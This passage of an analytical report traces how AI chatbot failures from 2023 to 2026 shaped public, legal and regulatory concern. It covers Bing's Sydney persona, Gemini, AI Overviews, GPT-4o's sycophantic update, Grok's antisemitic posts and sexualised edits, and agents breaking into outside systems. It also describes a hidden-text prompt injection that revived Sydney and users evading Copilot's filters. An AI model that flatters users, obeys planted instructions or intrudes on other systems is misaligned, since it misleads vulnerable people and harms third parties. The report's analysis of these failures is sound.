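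Worry has kept growing since then on some measures, for reasons even less related to Bing. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of American adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 30% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. In March 2026, 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones, according to YouGov (2026). Jobs are now a major concern. In Pew Research Center's latest survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.

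There is good evidence of lasting concern about AI among the general public from 2023 onwards, but almost none that Sydney caused it. The pattern in Pew's figures makes a large effect unlikely. If a shock in February had raised concern and the fix had calmed people, the figure should have fallen back, but it stayed at 50% or more for three years. A continuing cause, such as the spread of AI into work and daily life, fits better. Sydney may still have made some people readier to believe Hinton and others a few months later. The polls can't rule that out because they didn't include a question about it.

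### Lawmakers and Russell's testimony

Sydney prompted a new round of calls for regulation in February 2023, but politicians who wanted rules for AI were not necessarily worried about rogue chatbots. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman who had called for regulation, told Morning Consult that AI was "a word prediction algorithm" that could not reason about the world. He saw no need to fear it, but he wanted to avoid repeating what happened with social media, which companies had spread through people's lives before anyone properly understood it.

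The clearest use of Sydney in lawmaking came on 25 July 2023, when Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He cited Roose's conversation with Sydney as part of his case for stronger regulation, more than five months after Microsoft had contained the episode. The Center for Human-Compatible AI reprinted his testimony on 11 September in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), so the argument was still circulating almost seven months after Microsoft imposed its limits.

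Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, used Sydney to illustrate a concern he already held. He told the senators that he had worked on AI for over 40 years and had spent the last decade researching how people could keep control of machines more powerful than themselves. He would very probably have asked for regulation even if Bing had been perfectly polite, but he would have lacked a widely known case of a company releasing a system that behaved in ways the company had not intended.

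It is not known how much the example impressed the senators. The official record of the hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists only one newspaper article submitted by a senator. It came from Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, and was about the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT had taken on human workers.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, publicly reassured people that the government was looking carefully at the risks of AI, but he was responding to the statement of 30 May 2023, in which a few hundred experts and executives warned of the risk of extinction from AI. He had to answer that warning, whereas Sydney's misbehaviour had apparently not required a response from him.

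No law or penalty is known to have resulted from Sydney. Policy makers continued to use it to illustrate arguments that people were already making. This is a weak form of lasting concern, but more than Tay is known to have left.

### The tests in India and OpenAI's board

A more unusual consequence emerged in 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* published an account of why OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in November 2023. Keach Hagey, a reporter at the paper, drew the account from a book she was writing about OpenAI. Altman had returned within a week of his dismissal. One of the board's grievances dated from before Bing's launch.

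According to Windows Central's summary of the article, Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. OpenAI's directors did not hear of this through official channels. One independent director learned of it from an employee just after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

These tests were part of Microsoft's work on the chatbot it called Sydney. Gupta complained from India in the same season about a rude bot of that name, so the board may not have been told about the system she was complaining about. That link is likely but not certain, because Microsoft had also tested older models in India.

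*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's account, lists several reasons besides the tests why the board distrusted Altman. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, but the board member Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to find that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, called Hagey's article by far the most complete account of the dismissal, though he had been defending a similar version of events since soon after the dismissal.

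The India tests are therefore a poor example of lasting fear of Sydney. The directors objected to not being informed, and would have done so even if the bot had behaved well. Nothing in the summaries suggests that they dismissed Altman over Bing's threats or declarations of love. As with Lee Luda, the lasting trouble came from what a company had done before the public saw anything wrong.

The account does strengthen one criticism of the release. Microsoft's executives had said that only public use could have revealed Sydney's behaviour. If the tests in India skipped the joint safety board, Microsoft passed up at least one chance for someone outside its own team to question the tests.

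### Copilot in February 2024

The limits of February 2023 made Sydney hard to reach but did not remove it. Cristiano Giardina, a developer, revived the persona with a website called "Bring Sydney Back". The site contained a message coloured to be invisible to people, but Bing could read it, and it overrode the system prompt. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a model treats as instructions. It works because a language model receives its operator's rules and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

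In February 2024, a year after the original outbursts, Bing Chat, which Microsoft had by then renamed Copilot, made the news again for similar replies. Users shared prompts that got it to threaten people, and in some conversations it encouraged suicide. Many users recognised the tone, and some said that Sydney had returned.

Microsoft replied that people had produced these answers by deliberately trying to get around its safety filters, and that this was "not something people will experience when using the service as intended". The company had given much the same explanation for Tay and, in milder form, for Sydney. The explanation was probably true of most of the screenshots, since some of the prompts were elaborate. But it is a weak defence for answers about suicide, because a desperate person may well use a chatbot in ways its operator did not intend.

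Microsoft also left the version that had produced Sydney available through a setting called Creative Mode until 6 August 2024, nearly 18 months after it capped conversation length. It is not clear that Sydney was the reason Microsoft removed the setting. On the definition used here, containment still took three days, because the cap largely ended the behaviour for ordinary users. If containment means removing the cause, it took about a year and a half.

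Users' quick recognition of Sydney in 2024 shows that some people still remembered the episode, but not that they were worried. Many were trying to bring the persona back, presumably because they enjoyed it.

### Later chatbots and Kevin Roose

Sydney's most unusual legacy appeared in other companies' chatbots. After Roose's column, his friends and readers kept sending him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile to him. He wrote about them in the *New York Times* in 2024, and *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) used his experience as its main example. When someone asked Google's Gemini about Roose, it answered that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Meta's Llama 3 gave a harsher answer, a rant of several paragraphs that accused him of making Sydney "feel special and unique" and then manipulating it, and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

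The likely explanation, according to AI researchers including some who had worked on Bing, is the models' training data. Roose's column and transcript were widely discussed online, and companies collected much of that discussion along with the rest of the web and trained new models to predict it. Such a model learns which words tend to appear near Roose's name, and many of them would have been about a chatbot that lost its freedom after talking to him. When a user asks how the model feels about Roose, resentment is a plausible continuation because the training data includes a story in which a chatbot would have reason to resent him.

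On 2 August 2024 a Twitter user got the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to imitate Sydney and rant about Roose. A base model has not yet been trained to act as a polite assistant, so its output shows fairly directly what it absorbed from its training data. Llama could evidently produce the character without any contact with Microsoft's software. Further training usually keeps such characters out of ordinary conversations, but the screenshots suggest that it sometimes fails.

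This is good evidence that later models had learned about Sydney, but weaker evidence that the Roose articles made them hostile. The question "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?" invites an opinion, and people rarely share screenshots of bland answers. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one of them on data without any text about Sydney, and compare what they wrote about Roose. Krueger and Osler report no such test and say only that the explanation is likely.

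They also make the hostility look more mysterious than it was. As far as they know, the accusations did not come from human commentators, because people weren't accusing Roose of manipulating Sydney. But some people were making a similar complaint. In 2023 the novelist Gaitskill told Bing, in a published conversation, that some readers had found Roose creepy and pushy. The models could have picked up such complaints and repeated them in Sydney's voice without any bot having formed a grudge of its own.

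Krueger and Osler, philosophers at the University of Exeter, argue that such answers are a kind of gossip, though they do not think chatbots are conscious. By gossip they mean talk about an absent person that goes beyond common knowledge and accuses the person of breaking a norm. An error about a film date misleads the user who asked, but gossip can damage somebody who isn't part of the conversation and may never learn of it. Roose found out only because people told him, and as a newspaper columnist he could answer in public, which someone applying for a job or a flat could hardly do.

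The training-data effect makes failures harder for operators to contain. Bing's search function had already brought news about Sydney into later conversations with the same bot. Microsoft could restrict that, but it has no control over what other companies train on. The more people write about a failure, including to warn others of it, the more text there is for the next model to learn from. Developers could delete every mention of Sydney from their training data, but a model that had never read about such failures would be of little use to anyone trying to understand them.

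Sydney left lasting concern among AI specialists, although many of those who kept discussing it had already been worried about AI. In 2023 they argued over whether Microsoft had merely skipped a training step. A better training process would make another Sydney less likely, but by 2024 specialists also had evidence that a persona could persist after its operator's fix, both in the original model and in other companies' systems. Those findings reached researchers and the readers of a few newspaper articles, and they came too late to explain why so many Americans had become more worried about AI by the summer of 2023.

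## Failures patched within days in 2024 and 2025

By 2024 chatbots had far more users than Tay or the early Bing, and their operators usually acted quickly once embarrassing screenshots spread. Between February 2024 and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI all withdrew or corrected a product within days of a public failure. These failures did not all fade from public memory in the same way, so the speed of the response did not decide how people remembered them.

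### Gemini's pictures of the past

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it made historically inaccurate pictures of people. When they asked for popes, Vikings or the US Founding Fathers, it produced women and people of various races. It also showed Black and Asian people in Nazi German uniforms. Some users complained that it refused to draw white people even when asked to.

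The pictures went viral in the week of 19 February. Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini at Google, admitted that it was "missing the mark here", according to Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*. On Thursday 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people, so containment took a few days at most.

A day later, Google's senior vice president Raghavan (2024) apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, because its users live all over the world, but the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked or why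 testers had missed such obvious cases. He wrote that the feature had launched three weeks earlier, whereas Fortune (2024) dated the version that caused the trouble to 15 February.

Many people read the failure as political bias. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described images "often downplaying or even ignoring White people", and Musk, whose company sells a rival chatbot, joined the criticism on X. The charge was easy to believe because the errors all leaned the same way and came from Google's deliberate attempt to add variety to its pictures, though it had not intended these results. Microsoft, by contrast, could blame trolls for Tay, and nobody had designed Sydney's personality. Gemini's critics were therefore angry with Google and the supposed views of its employees, and few argued that AI itself was out of control.

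Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 5.4% in the days after the pause, erasing $96.9 billion of its market value, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. Estimates of the loss on the worst single day range from $70 billion to $80 billion. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024) attributed the fall to investors' doubts about whether Google could get AI right at all, so the losses are a poor measure of how much the failure offended people. Fortune also described a company that seemed to have lost its early lead to OpenAI. Investors' fear that Google would be left behind was almost the opposite of a fear of AI. By late April Alphabet was worth more than $2 trillion, well above its value before the pause.

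Google took much longer to repair the feature than to switch it off. It began letting users generate pictures of people again in late August 2024, about six months after the shutdown, and at first only for some paying customers.

The episode remained an issue longest in politics. In July 2025, 17 months after the pause, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the AI that federal agencies may buy. Its first example was a model that had drawn popes, Vikings and the American founders with the wrong race or sex. The order named no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connected the example to Gemini and to an image tool from Meta. The order requires agencies to buy only "neutral, nonpartisan" models and largely leaves the private market alone.

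This counts as lasting concern under the definition used here, although the failure injured nobody and Google stopped it within days. Gemini's critics had the backing of a political movement that already distrusted Google and came to power the following year.

### Glue on pizza

In mid-May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, above the ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing an overview that recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, and another that treated eating rocks as sensible. AI Overviews is not quite a chatbot, since it answers a query once and doesn't hold a conversation, but the public encountered it in the same way, through screenshots of absurd, fluently written replies.

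Liz Reid, then head of Google Search, explained the errors on 30 May in Google's *AI Overviews*. The system finds pages that rank highly for the query and is supposed to include only information that those pages support. This should prevent the model from making things up, but it also means that a bad page can produce a bad answer. There is hardly any serious writing about how many rocks a person should eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The overview presented it as advice. The suggestion to use glue came from a joke on a discussion forum.

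Reid also complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". She wrote that overviews with dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression had never appeared. If she was right, some of the most alarming examples were hoaxes, and a count of shared screenshots would exaggerate how often and how badly the system failed. Outsiders would have had difficulty checking her claim, because Google was changing the answers at the same time.

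Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, used less satire and forum material, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query. Reid reported violations of the company's content rules on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers and doesn't count those that were merely wrong. She also claimed overviews were about as accurate as an older Google feature that quotes a web page above the results, but gave no numbers for either.

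Google took about a week to contain the errors, longer than Microsoft took with Tay or Sydney, though no single measure ended them. The slower response did not make people noticeably more afraid. Most laughed, and the serious criticism was about Google's power over the web. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* warned that people would have fewer and fewer reasons to visit other sites if Google answered their questions itself. 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* dismissed Reid's post as "excuses for its terrible AI product" and objected to a fundamental change in how people find information.

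No known independent survey measured trust in Google's answers just before and after the glue episode. By October 2024 Google had extended AI Overviews to more than 100 countries. In August 2025 Reid (2025) claimed in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people were happier with Search and were using it more than ever. In a later interview, summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said AI Overviews were increasing the total number of searches. These are Google's claims about its own product, and use is a poor measure of trust because Google shows the overviews whether or not people ask for them. Still, ridicule clearly did not make Google retreat. By November 2025, according to PPC Land, a monitoring company had begun to find advertisements inside the overviews.

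### The update that flattered everyone

People also treated OpenAI's failure in April 2025 as a joke at first. On 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version praised almost anything. One widely shared Reddit post showed it calling a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". People called this "glazing", slang for excessive praise, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the word when he promised a fix. The technical term is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of the truth.

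Some of the replies were worrying from the start. In a test that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeated, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT, which had no way to know the user was pretending, supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days from the first release, and less from the first widespread complaints.

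OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came as the rollback finished and blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". The programmer Willison (2025) found it thin, though he thought it notable that OpenAI had written about the problem at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was much more useful. During training, OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them on several measures and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update it added a measure based on whether ChatGPT users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People often give a thumbs up to a reply that agrees with them, so the new measure seems to have weakened the main one, which had limited flattery.

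For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and a flattering one 0.7. If only quality counts, training favours the honest reply. Now suppose users' approval counts equally, and the honest reply scores 0.5 for approval and the flattering one 0.9. The totals are 1.4 and 1.6, so training favours the flattering reply, even though the quality scores haven't changed. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its real scores or weights. It thought that several changes, each of which had looked good on its own, had together caused the problem.

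Ordinary users had helped to spoil the model, as trolls had helped to spoil Tay, but they had done so by rewarding replies they liked. OpenAI did not blame them and wrote that interpreting their feedback was its own responsibility.

Some expert testers had also warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, a small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like being flattered.

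OpenAI promised to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to stop a release, to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to what testers noticed in conversation. It also described the danger more frankly than it had a few days earlier, saying the update had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and linking such behaviour to mental health and emotional dependence. It admitted that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus.

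### From flattery to delusions and deaths

Within weeks, people had stopped treating the subject as a joke. In early May 2025 *Rolling Stone* published accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had apparently encouraged. A blog post from that time, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argued that the April update had made this much worse but that "the pattern isn't new". Its writer wanted to know how often this happened, but nobody could say. In June Kashmir Hill described further cases in the *New York Times*, and her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy, which traced the problem to the April update.

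In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. In November lawyers filed seven more suits against the company in California, four of them over suicides. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The claims were unproven, but they linked sycophancy to harm to specific people, whereas most people had first met the word in jokes about bad business ideas.

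State officials also took up the issue. In September the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve OpenAI's restructuring plans, wrote to the company about the deaths and demanded better safety for young users. In October California adopted a law requiring operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Its sponsor had introduced the bill in January, so the April update cannot have been the reason for it. In December, more than seven months after the rollback, around 40 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies.

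If GPT-4o harmed these people, it did so in versions that OpenAI considered normal, rather than in the faulty release that was online for less than a week. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished sending out that update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The four people in the November suits died between June and August, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who also sued, spent three weeks in May, after the rollback, convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery with ChatGPT's help.

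Nobody has published a good estimate of the harm the April update did by itself. Researchers would need to compare conversations from those days with conversations just before and after, and find out what happened to the users. Five days is long enough for a chatbot to push someone in crisis towards a terrible decision, and with hundreds of millions of users it would be surprising if the update had hurt no one. But the evidence that it was a bad release is much stronger than the evidence that it caused any particular injury.

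Figures for chatbots in general are larger but no easier to interpret. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations that suggested suicidal plans. Many of them would have been ill or desperate without ChatGPT, and some may have got help from it, so the figures indicate how many vulnerable people a flattering model can reach but don't measure how many it has harmed.

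The rollback had also restored a model that many people loved for its warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Some Bing users had complained that Microsoft's limits made the product useless, but GPT-4o's defenders often wrote as if they had lost a friend, and the warmth they missed was close to the quality that the lawsuits described as dangerous.

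### Grok and the instructions behind it

xAI's chatbot, Grok, failed twice within eight weeks in 2025. Grok answers publicly on X when someone mentions its account, so, like Tay, it can spread its mistakes without anybody taking a screenshot.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. This went on for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorised modification" to Grok's system prompt early that morning, telling it to give a specific answer on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

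Much of the reaction was mockery. Altman wrote that he was sure xAI would soon provide "a full and transparent explanation", then parodied Grok by changing the subject to South Africa. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's replies around the clock. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had also that week questioned how many Jews died in the Holocaust. xAI did not make clear whether the same change was responsible.

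Because a system prompt is easy to rewrite, a failure can be introduced as quickly as it can be contained. One person at xAI apparently changed Grok overnight so that it kept bringing up a political topic, and the company could undo the change just as easily.

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, a user asked Grok which historical figure would best deal with a person who had supposedly celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and it answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." It commented on the person's Jewish-sounding surname, called itself "MechaHitler", wrote violent sexual fantasies about another X user and gave advice on breaking into his home. Jewish Insider reported that Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts "mind-boggling, toxic and potentially explosive".

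The faulty version ran for 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first appearance, before xAI paused Grok's replies on X on the evening of 8 July. The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Later that week xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and explained that an update late on 7 July had accidentally switched on old instructions, as described in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. To find the instructions responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduced the lines xAI blamed, which instructed Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to "keep it engaging". Grok was therefore following its instructions when it answered extremist posts in kind.

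In an August letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and stressed that the underlying model had not changed. This is believable, but it explains what triggered Grok's posts better than it explains their content. Plenty of people are blunt, engaging and rude about political correctness without praising Hitler. The members of Congress had asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the problem lay in Grok's training data and that the usual instructions merely hid it. Lim did not answer that question by saying the model was unchanged, since the same model had written the posts. Running the old instructions on several companies' models would help settle the question, but xAI is not known to have published such a test.

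The promises made in May were also not enough. Publishing a system prompt helps outsiders only if it contains all the instructions a bot receives, and in July a change elsewhere in the code added instructions that nobody expected.

### Governments respond to Grok

Governments reacted to Grok more quickly than to any earlier chatbot covered here. On 9 July a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The Independent's *Turkish court bans Elon Musk's Grok after chatbot insulted president Erdogan* described the same ruling as a ban on the whole chatbot. Daily Sabah called the accompanying investigation Turkey's first into any chatbot. Insulting the president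 is a crime in Turkey, so prosecutors could use an existing law.

Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate. Daily Sabah linked the request to Grok's offensive remarks about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, while Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*, described it as a response to antisemitism. Kroet also dated Grok's doubts about the Holocaust to July, although The Decoder had reported similar remarks in May, so the press was already conflating the two episodes.

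The Commission could act under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and allows fines of up to 6% of annual global revenue. It called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting the following week, according to The Nightly's *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*. On 19 September, more than two months after xAI had stopped the posts, the Commission sent X formal questions about Grok that covered the antisemitic material (IT-Online carries the Commission's account). In November, new posts by Grok drew complaints, and a Commission spokesman called the posts "appalling" (Foo, 2025, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*).

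The Commission fined X €120 million in December, but for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and giving researchers too little data. It did not open a formal investigation of Grok until 26 January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows that sexualised images were the main reason. The July posts were part of Grok's record by then. The Record reported that a Commission spokesman complained that month that this was "not the first time" and recalled the earlier questions about Holocaust material.

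Within days, 20 members of the US House of Representatives, all but one of them Democrats, wrote to Musk. They noted in their letter, published by Josh Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), that many of the posts were still online. One signatory, Jake Auchincloss, had said in 2023 that AI was only a word-prediction algorithm and no cause for fear. He could sign without changing that view because the letter was about what xAI had done and what children might have read. Later in July, 16 senators also wrote to the company, calling its failure to prevent hate speech "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic", according to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok's Blatant Antisemitic Language on X* (2025), published by John Hickenlooper's office.

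The US government still gave xAI a contract. On 14 July, six days after the posts, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had probably prepared them long before the posts, but they evidently saw no reason to hold xAI's back. Ten Jewish House Democrats objected in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and asked whether Musk could alter the military's version of Grok by himself. Nine days after the contracts were announced, Trump signed the order against "woke" AI, whose examples included historically false pictures but not praise for Hitler. A headline writer at Gizmodo wondered whether MechaHitler could pass the order's test.

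When six Democratic senators challenged the Pentagon's use of Grok in 2026, they cited its antisemitic posts from July 2025 along with newer complaints about sexual images. Like the Gemini pictures, the posts had left a lasting grievance, mostly against Musk and his company. People who disliked Musk for other reasons were the most likely to hold it.

### Why sycophancy was different

How long each failure lasted doesn't explain its lasting effects. xAI stopped Grok within 16 hours in July 2025, yet officials were still citing its posts half a year later. Google took about a week to deal with AI Overviews' advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks, which people remember mainly as a joke. Critics of Gemini and Grok both found politicians who already had a dispute with the company. People who laughed at AI Overviews had no comparable cause, except for publishers, who complained about losing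 readers.

GPT-4o did not already have such opponents, and its failure seemed the mildest of all, since a chatbot that compliments people is less offensive than one that praises Hitler. People laughed at first, and OpenAI fixed the fault within days and explained itself better than Microsoft, Google or xAI did. Yet the episode became part of a serious argument about what chatbots do to vulnerable people, because families and former users came forward with injuries that a court could consider. The argument also spread to other companies' products, which anger at Google or Musk had mostly not done.

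Grok also had a victim, the man whose rape it described, but most people could see the harm as abuse by a company's reckless product. The families who sued OpenAI described harm that was harder to dismiss. Their relatives had used an ordinary product in private, often for months, and nobody had seen public screenshots that could have warned them. Quickly rolling back the faulty update could not reassure people about this kind of harm, which had happened before the update and continued after it.

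This also limits how much of the concern can be attributed to the April update. The Raines would have had the same reason to sue if OpenAI had never released it. The update did make "sycophancy" a familiar word, and it led OpenAI to acknowledge in writing, on 2 May 2025, that a flattering chatbot could endanger people's mental health. Later critics could use both the word and the acknowledgment.

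## Failures with outside victims in 2026 and the response to them

In 2026, AI failures harmed people and organisations outside the conversation on a larger scale than before. Grok edited photographs of real people on X to undress them, and AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. xAI took about two weeks to impose its main restriction on Grok, while OpenAI acted against its agents within days of the first public report of their break-in. If people's reactions depended on how quickly a failure was contained, Grok should have caused lasting alarm and the agents should soon have been forgotten.

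### Grok and photographs of real people

Shortly before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any image on X, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Many users asked Grok to put women and children in bikinis or sexual poses, or to remove their clothes, and it posted the results publicly. Some users had made such requests since at least May 2025, but the requests became a trend in late December, and major news outlets began covering them in the first days of January.

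Elon Musk, the chatbot's owner, treated the failure lightly at first. On 2 January he wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. PBS reported that journalists who asked about the images of undressed women received only the reply "legacy media lies".

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The longer period explains only part of the difference, because the Center's estimate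 is also higher per day, at about 270,000 images compared with 200,000. The newspaper counted only images of women and used a cautious method.

The figure for children is less precise than it looks. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* puts it at 23,338, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images. If Grok made at least 3 million images, each sampled image represents at least 150, so the estimate is based on at most about 156 pictures. The group did not examine the original photos or the prompts, so some of the 3 million images may show consenting adults or people who don't exist. Even if only a tenth showed real people who had not consented, Grok would have wronged far more people than Tay did.

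xAI restricted the feature in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) pointed out that the separate Grok app still made pictures for anyone. On 14 January xAI said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

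Containment took 12 days, counting from 2 January, when several large news organisations were covering the story. That is a minimum, because the app reportedly went on digitally undressing people after 14 January, and in June *Wired* was still finding sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok. xAI could have acted faster, since in July 2025 it had paused Grok's replies on X within 16 hours after the chatbot praised Hitler.

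Some of the people in the pictures sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January, three teenagers from Tennessee followed in March, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June. By early March the Irish police had 244 investigations open, about half of them into child sexual abuse material. No earlier chatbot failure covered here had left so many people with a plausible legal claim over the bot's own output.

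Governments acted without waiting for the courts. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general on 14 January, and the European Commission by the end of the month. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, searched its Paris offices in February. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had violated the country's privacy law.

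The three Asian governments had restored access by 1 February, and Malaysia and the Philippines did so because of new or promised safeguards. Containment therefore calmed regulators enough to end the emergency measures, but not the investigations, which concerned pictures that Grok had already made.

### How much Grok had to do with the EU ban

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

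The demand for a ban predated the scandal. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for action against apps that undress people in photos, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). The law that eventually contained the ban, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's AI Act, was proposed on 19 November 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), about a month before Grok got its new button.

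The members of the European Parliament in charge of the package left a ban on AI nudification apps out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. A coalition of 57 members then pushed for a ban, and lawmakers included it in a political deal on 11 March 2026. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) called the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal". Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* also linked the ban to Grok. Parliament adopted the final package on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, but members were voting on the whole package, not the ban alone.

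The Grok scandal probably produced the majority for a ban, although it did not give lawmakers the idea. It also came at a convenient time, because lawmakers could add the ban to a package they were already negotiating. Political scientists expect roughly this of a focusing event, and Grok fits Birkland's definition of one better than Tay or Sydney did. The harm was obvious and fell mostly on an identifiable group, women and girls.

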